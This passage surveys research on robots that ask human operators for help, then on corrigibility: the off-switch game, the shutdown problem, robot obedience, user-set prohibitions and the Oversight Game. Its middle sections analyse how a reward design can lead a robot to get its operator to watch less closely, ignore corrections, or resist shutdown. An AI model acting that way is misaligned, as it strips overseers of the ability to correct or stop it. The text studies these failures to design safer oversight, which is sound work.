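*Humans-Robots Sliding Collaboration Control in Complex Environments with Adjustable Autonomy*, by Cote, Canu and colleagues including Mouaddib (2012), extended this line of work to groups. In its Human Help Provider MDP, several robots detect difficult situations and send different types of requests to several humans. A controller assigns each request based on what it has learned about each person's abilities, and tries to limit how much it bothers everyone.

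With many robots, a single model of the whole group quickly becomes too big to solve. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an auction. At each step, every robot calculates its expected reward with and without the operator's help and bids the difference. It adds a bonus for requests that would reveal more about the operator, since the other robots can learn from its request whether asking is worthwhile. The operator helps the highest bidder, and all the robots learn from the result how skilled the operator is.

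For two robots with ten tasks each, the auction did about as well as the full model when the bonus had a moderate weight. It took 2 minutes per decision, compared with 10.5 for the full model. With three robots, the full model took about 193 minutes for the same number of trial runs. In a second simulation, four robots crossed a city and needed a human to free them whenever they failed. The auction earned an average reward of −132, compared with −200 for a method by Dahiya and colleagues that assumes the operator's success rates are known. It also did better with every group size from two to eight robots.

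These margins mostly measure the harm from assuming the wrong skill level, because the simulation gave neither method the operator's true skill level, which only the older one needed. The auction is also slow. Each robot had two minutes to compute each bid, while the older method computed its whole policy in about 15 seconds, though Costen and colleagues expect faster code to help. They also assume that the operator's skill stays the same throughout a run and that the operator can switch between robots instantly. The second assumption leaves out the delay in getting an operator's attention, which the 2010 model was designed to handle.

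### Staying safe until help comes

None of these estimates will always be right, so a robot also needs a plan that is safe when the human is much slower than expected. Zilberstein, a co-author of the 2010 model, distinguishes between machines that plan for human help and machines that don't. A Roomba vacuum cleaner's planning doesn't include the possibility that a person could carry it upstairs. The Curiosity rover on Mars enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers to send a new plan, but its planning doesn't include what they might do. A vacuum cleaner that texted its owner to ask to be carried upstairs, and planned for the wait, would be planning for human help, as the robot in the 2010 model does.

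A machine is in a *live state* if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a *dead end* if it can't. A rover waiting for help is in a live state while its battery is charged, but at a dead end if the battery goes flat and it has no way to recharge. Zilberstein calls a system *strong* if it plans with human help in mind and always stays in a live state, however late that help comes. This guarantee assumes that the human eventually acts and that the model of human behavior is right.

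*When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help* (Andrés, De Barros and colleagues, 2018) uses "dead end" differently. Its robots call a human when they reach an unavoidable dead end instead of giving up. If the human can get the robot out, the state is still live in Zilberstein's sense.

The 2010 model does not produce a strong system in general. It has only one reward, so the planner can trade safety for time, as the rough-patch robot does when it crosses alone because its operator rarely responds. Zilberstein would have the planner first keep the robot in a live state and only then minimise the cost of reaching the goal. With those priorities, the rough-patch robot would wait at the edge of the patch as long as its battery lasted.

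Separating them may also make planning easier. In large problems, there is often no time to plan for every possible state before the robot moves. Zilberstein hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can be complete with respect to safety even if it does not yet reach the goal. The 2015 paper proposes this approach but does not test it.

A strong system must also cope with human error. Zilberstein suggests that it could override human actions that lead to dead ends. This goes well beyond the 2010 model, in which a fully attentive operator can steer freely. Such overrides make the robot safer only if it correctly identifies the dead ends and the human's goal.

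### Experiments with people

Two older papers tested control switching with human operators. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues had 23 people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back. Each person used a joystick in one run and, in another, clicked on destinations for the robot to reach by itself. In a third run, they could switch between the two. Sensor noise disrupted the robot's navigation in one part of the maze, and in another part the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects.

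Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, added a program that could also switch control. They tested it on 16 of the same people in the same maze, then on 12 people with a real robot in a university building. The average completion times, in seconds, were:

| Experiment | Joystick only | Autonomy only | Operator switches | Program switches | Both can switch |
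|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze, 23 people | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Same maze, 16 people | not tested | not tested | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
| Real building, 12 people | 366.3 | not tested | 327.9 | not tested | 349.5 |

In the first experiment, operators were faster when they could switch modes than when they had only the joystick or only autonomy. They averaged 0.57 collisions per run with switching, against 2.43 with the joystick. Operators found switching less demanding than the joystick but more demanding than autonomy. The maze favored switching, because each single mode had a stretch designed to disrupt it. The experiment shows that trained people can tell when to switch, but it doesn't show how often switching would be worthwhile on real terrain.

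The program in the later experiments compares the robot's speed with the speed an ideal planner would choose on the same map. It smooths the difference, *e*, over time:

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

A single bad reading therefore has little effect. Starting from zero, *E* passes the threshold of 0.07 only after 20 consecutive readings at the maximum error of 0.1 metres per second. A first version that switched control whenever *E* passed the threshold still switched far too often. Chiou and colleagues replaced it with graded rules, which also prevent a switch while the robot is reversing, since the driver may be getting it out of a corner.

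The program seemed to help in the maze, but practice may explain much of the improvement, as Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. The participants had driven the same course seven months earlier, and when both they and the program could switch, the program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run.

With the real robot, operators who could switch were about 10% faster than with the joystick. When the program could switch too, the time did not differ significantly from either of the other modes, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest effect. The operators and the program also conflicted over control. When an operator drove up to a hazard sign to read it, the program detected a lack of progress towards the goal and switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back. Switches rose from 9.1 to 15.1 per run. The program made only 3.4 of these, so the operators were also switching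 more often. Runs with more switches by the program took longer, perhaps because the conflict slowed people down or because the program stepped in more often for slow drivers.

The same conflict could arise in the 2010 model, because it lets the robot take back control at any time. These experiments don't test the model's attention levels, because the operators sat at the controls throughout and nobody had to call them away from other work.

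### Making engagement part of the plan

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, by Shekhar and colleagues, addresses several of these problems by adding an *interaction context* to the state. This records who has the initiative, how the other party may respond, and whether the task is going normally or has entered recovery. The planner can then account for how a request now will affect the operator's engagement later. If engagement is declining, the robot may delay, ask for confirmation or continue alone. For example, a robot whose last three calls were unnecessary might save the next one for a serious problem. In *When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), the robot similarly takes the human's trust into account when deciding whether to ask.

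The 2010 model already included part of this, because the robot's requests change the operator's attention level. The new framework adds initiative and recovery, and lets the robot's earlier choices affect responsiveness. Shekhar and colleagues say that a 2021 model by Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, which included the probability that support is available, did not do this.

The framework requires the robot to know the interaction context. Shekhar and colleagues deliberately leave out hidden beliefs, so the robot would still misjudge an operator who seems engaged but is too tired to drive well, unless the designer added something like the fatigue estimate for the drone. They also restrict the framework to one human and one machine. They report that it produces richer policies than existing models, but their extended abstract gives no figures and leaves the proofs and experimental details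 to a longer version.

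## Judging whether such a robot stays open to correction

A robot built on the 2010 model calls its operator when the benefits of help outweigh the drawbacks. But the people responsible for the robot may want to stop it when it has not called. *Corrigibility* is a machine's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

Soares and colleagues explain in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a machine that maximises some objective usually achieves less of it once switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. The *shutdown problem* is to change the machine's objective so that it lets people switch it off but otherwise behaves as before. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues write in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that the best Soares and colleagues achieved was a robot indifferent between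 disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to resist shutdown or to protect the switch, so a small advantage to either option would determine which it chose.

### Deferring to a better driver

The MI-MDP robot defers because its operator can do some things better, and it treats the reward as known. Suppose the rough patch is a bed of seedlings that the operator wants undisturbed, but the designer omitted seedlings from the reward. With a success rate of 0.99, crossing alone is worth 200 × 0.99 − 101 = 97, against 82 for asking, so the robot crosses. Even if the operator is already at full attention, the robot still crosses by itself, because its own crossing is worth 93 and the operator's is worth 87.

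An attentive operator can still steer the robot away from the edge. But the policy depends only on the task state and the operator's attention level, so the robot learns nothing from the intervention about what the operator wants. Once it has control again, it heads back to the seedlings.

The policy may also have the robot ask the operator to watch less closely, because attention lowers the reward. Suppose three easy cells lie before the patch and the operator starts at level 2, which subtracts 4 points per step. Staying at level 2 for all four steps would subtract 16 points. If the robot asks the operator to drop a level on each of the first two cells, and the operator always agrees, attention subtracts only 6. The robot then enters the patch with the operator at level 0, at least two steps away from being able to take control, and the crossing takes only one step. The penalty on attention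 is enough to produce this behaviour, even if nobody designed the robot to escape supervision. The model includes no penalty for the operator's lost chance to intervene.

### Deferring because the robot is unsure what the human wants

In the off-switch game, the robot tries to maximise what the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows what the action is worth, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

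Suppose the robot estimates that crossing the patch is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, since the operator may care about the seedlings. Crossing at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the operator always chooses correctly, it crosses in the good case and stops in the bad one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. Waiting is better by 4 points, even though crossing is probably fine.

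Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about the action's value without any penalty for waiting, and such information can't lower the expected score of a robot that uses it properly.

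Real humans make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model a human who chooses wrongly with a fixed probability. If that probability is *e*, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e$$

(The paper's main theorem has a misprint in the last term, but the proof gives this version.) The value falls to 4 at *e* = 1/3, and if the human is less reliable than that, the robot does better to cross without waiting.

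Their formula also allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so carelessly approving bad actions never by itself makes asking worse than acting. Wrongly stopping good actions can make it worse. If the human stops every bad crossing but also more than half of the good ones, the robot does better to act alone.

The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the crossing is good with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so an error rate of 2% is enough to make acting better. A completely certain robot has no reason to wait for anyone who ever errs. This can be reasonable when the human is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the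 car should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong will also decline to wait for a human.

A designer could get the robot to defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this lowered the value the robot produced for its user, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

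### Why a random human gives no reason to wait

All of this depends on the human's decision being related to the action's value. If the human approves the crossing with probability *p* regardless of its value, the decision gives the robot no information about that value, and waiting is worth 4*p*, which is never more than 4.

The operator in the MI-MDP is a chance element of this kind, because neither the response rate nor the success rate depends on whether the crossing is a good idea. The rough-patch robot still asks because its operator has better actions. In the off-switch game, however, the human can only allow or stop the robot's own action, and so can contribute only information.

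To change this, the builder would have to add uncertainty about the reward to the MI-MDP and also make the operator's behaviour depend on the true reward, so that the robot could learn about the reward when the operator steers it away from the seedlings. Uncertainty alone would not be enough because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a planner that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were certain.

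The off-switch game leaves out most of what the 2010 model covers. It consists of a single decision, the human is always available, and asking carries no penalty. Suppose asking took off 5 points, as getting the rough-patch operator ready does at a response rate of 0.8. Waiting for a perfect human would then be worth 3 points and crossing at once would be worth 4, so the robot would cross without asking. The human is also the game's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. Garber and colleagues (2025) let the human and the robot see different things. According to *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), they found that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown.

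### Learning preferences from an imperfect human

In the original game, the robot's uncertainty is an assumption. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) derive it from data in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as preferring one risotto recipe to another, and the robot estimates the human's utility from them. The robot then puts a new option into effect, keeps the old one or defers to the human. The human is *boundedly rational*, which here means he or she may confuse two options of similar value.

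They prove that deferring to such a human is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of the human's utility. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference, but it isn't sufficient, because the human's errors may still outweigh what the robot would learn. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a range of possible functions sometimes did, and it made little difference which of three methods they used to compute the range. The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it, but the practical point is sound. A robot whose software produces one best guess about its owner's wishes has no reason to defer, even when the guess is based on very little data.

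Benavoli and colleagues interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch. But a robot can act without asking and still stop when someone presses the switch. The rough-patch robot leaves its off switch working, although an operator at attention level 0 could not stop it in time.

They also find that when communication is penalised, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages. The 2010 model does penalise them, with good reason, because the operator has other work to do.

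### The case against full obedience

A robot that followed every order would be easy to correct, but it could never do better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the action that best fits that estimate, even if the human has just ordered a different one. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, the best such robot does better on average than an obedient one, provided its model is right. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

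Milli and colleagues then ask what happens when the robot's model is wrong. Their robot describes each action by *features*, such as time taken or energy used, and estimates how much the human cares about each. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered obeyed less than it should have, and could score lower than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but eventually outscored the obedient robot. The seedlings are a missing feature for a robot that considers only travel time and getting stuck. It can't find any preference that would explain an order to stay off passable ground, so it treats the order as a mistake.

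Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. One way to do this is to include too many features in the robot's model rather than too few. Another is to have the robot choose the preferences that make the human's orders most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. With a suitable limit on the size of the estimates, a robot using this method follows the human's first order whenever some preference in its model could justify that order. Its behavior also doesn't change if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. The robot that would be optimal with a perfect model has neither guarantee.

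They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever its model recommends. For each order, it checks whether the model would have led it to obey if that order had been the first it received. If the answer is no too often, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

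### A price or a rule

All the robots so far, except the blindly obedient one, defer only while their model favours it. A designer who is worried about the seedlings could raise the price of acting alone, for example by subtracting 20 points whenever the robot crosses without the operator. Crossing would then be worth 77 to the robot with a success rate of 0.99. Asking is still worth 87 − 4/*q*, where *q* is the operator's response rate, so the penalty works only if *q* is above 0.4. Alternatively, the designer could forbid the robot to cross by itself:

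| Response rate *q* | Value of asking | Robot with a 20-point penalty | Points given up if crossing alone is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82 | asks | 15 |
| 0.5 | 79 | asks | 18 |
| 0.2 | 67 | crosses alone | 30 |
| 0.05 | 7 | crosses alone | 90 |

The last column compares asking with the 97 points for crossing freely. The penalty limits how much the robot will give up for the operator's consent, so the penalty stops protecting the seedlings when the operator is hard to reach. The prohibition protects them at any response rate.

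The Electric Elves system offered rules of this second kind. Scerri and colleagues describe how users could forbid particular states or actions, or require their Friday to reach a certain state or take a certain action. In chosen situations, some users allowed their Fridays only the action "ask". For instance, users who were always ready to decide when in the office at meeting time could keep the decision for themselves at those times. Other users ruled out rescheduling meetings to lunchtime.

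The planner had to comply because it never weighed these rules against expected utility. For each state, it recorded whether a policy could break a prohibition, which requirements the policy was sure to meet, and the policy's expected utility. It compared policies on these three points in that order. If the rules forbade every action in a state, the planner treated that state as forbidden, along with any earlier action that might lead there. Scerri and colleagues prove that if the planner has not marked the starting state as forbidden, the resulting policy has no chance of breaking a prohibition. When a prohibition and a requirement conflicted, the prohibition took priority, and the system could report the conflict to the user.

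These guarantees hold even if the designer has the rewards wrong, which is when the MI-MDP robot fails. They depend on the model of what can happen and on the robot recognising the situation the rule describes. They also cover only situations that someone thought to list. For the rough patch, for example, the designer would have to forbid the robot from lowering the operator's attention nearby as well as from crossing alone. A robot that is unsure of its owner's wishes may ask about something nobody listed, if it gives some probability to the owner objecting. If Friday is only allowed to ask, it can wait indefinitely, as its first version did.

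Constraints from users can make planning faster. Scerri and colleagues combined ten constraints from all their users and applied them to a meeting model with 2,760 states. The constraints removed 1,180 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. Planning took 28% less time, and 53% less in an enlarged model with 4,400 states. Even with all ten constraints, the planner had a great many policies to choose from, and no single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints.

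Overman and Bayati describe a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that also ranks objectives instead of adding them up. They say this satisfies formal criteria for corrigibility without requiring the machine to be uncertain about human preferences.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati's model extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, a machine with a fixed, already trained policy proposes an action and chooses either *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same moment, the human chooses *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the machine down only if the machine asks and the human oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead, so the human can't stop a machine that plays, even while watching it.

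The game is similar in structure to the 2010 model, in which the robot also decides when to ask and both asking and watching can lower the reward. The reference lists of *The Off-Switch Game*, *Should Robots be Obedient?* and *The Oversight Game* contain no work on adjustable autonomy. *Should Robots be Obedient?* comes closest, citing research on assistive teleoperation, where a robot infers what a person is trying to do from imprecise steering. It also cites Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), and Scerri and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Pynadath and Tambe whose title presents it as a response to "the call to arms". Both fields may therefore have drawn on Weld and Etzioni's paper, but neither the similarity nor these citations show that one field influenced the other.

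Overman and Bayati's main result, the *local alignment theorem*, concerns a machine that switches from ask to play in one state while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch does not lower the machine's expected reward, it does not lower the human's either. The theorem needs two assumptions. The game must be a *Markov potential game*, in which each player's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part that the player's own policy can't affect:

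$$V^{AI} = \Phi + U^{AI}(\pi_H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi + U^{H}(\pi_{AI})$$

Here *Φ* is the shared part, and *π<sub>H</sub>* and *π<sub>AI</sub>* are the two policies. The other assumption, called *ask-burden*, is that the human's private part does not fall when the machine asks less. In the proof, the machine's private part stays the same because it depends only on the human's policy, which has not changed. So if the machine's value has not fallen, neither has *Φ*. By the ask-burden assumption, the human's private part has not fallen either, so the human is no worse off.

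The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the machine and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The theorem is then true almost by definition, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other. The hard part is then writing the reward, where the game has the same weakness as the MI-MDP. If the list of unsafe actions omits crossing seedlings, the machine learns not to ask about it.

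Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most *κ* per step, the switch can lower the human's value by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. With *κ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.99, that limit is 200 points, four times the penalty for an unsafe action in their first experiment, so the guarantee is weak.

That experiment used a 10×12 grid. The machine had learned an efficient route before lava appeared in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and corrected the machine by picking a safe action at random. Entering lava subtracted 50 points, and asking and overseeing subtracted 0.1 each. As both learned, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. When the machine and human had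 different penalties, with *κ* = 0.5, violations still fell to zero, far better than the theoretical limit guarantees. The machine then asked in about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%.

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to let party guests in through a smart lock but doesn't say when their access should end. Two separately trained versions of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the assistant and the human. After training on 114 scenarios, the assistant asked in about 99% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, averaged over ten runs. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones.

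Overman and Bayati write that the method reduces safety violations in these tasks, but they report rewards and rates of asking and overseeing, not a violation rate. The rates do allow an estimate, because a violation at a risky state was possible only if one of the players failed to intervene. After training, this happened in at most about 1% of cases. Before training, both rates at risky states were around 85%, so one or both players could have failed to intervene in up to 30% of cases. The models were already fairly cautious then, probably because their instructions told them to ask or oversee when an action was risky or the task ambiguous. The clearest change came in safe states, where both rates fell from 40–50% to below 10%.

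In these scenarios, the simulated human could fail to look at a request, but every request they did look at led to a safe step. The experiment therefore leaves out wrong decisions by the human, which in the off-switch game determine whether a robot should defer at all.
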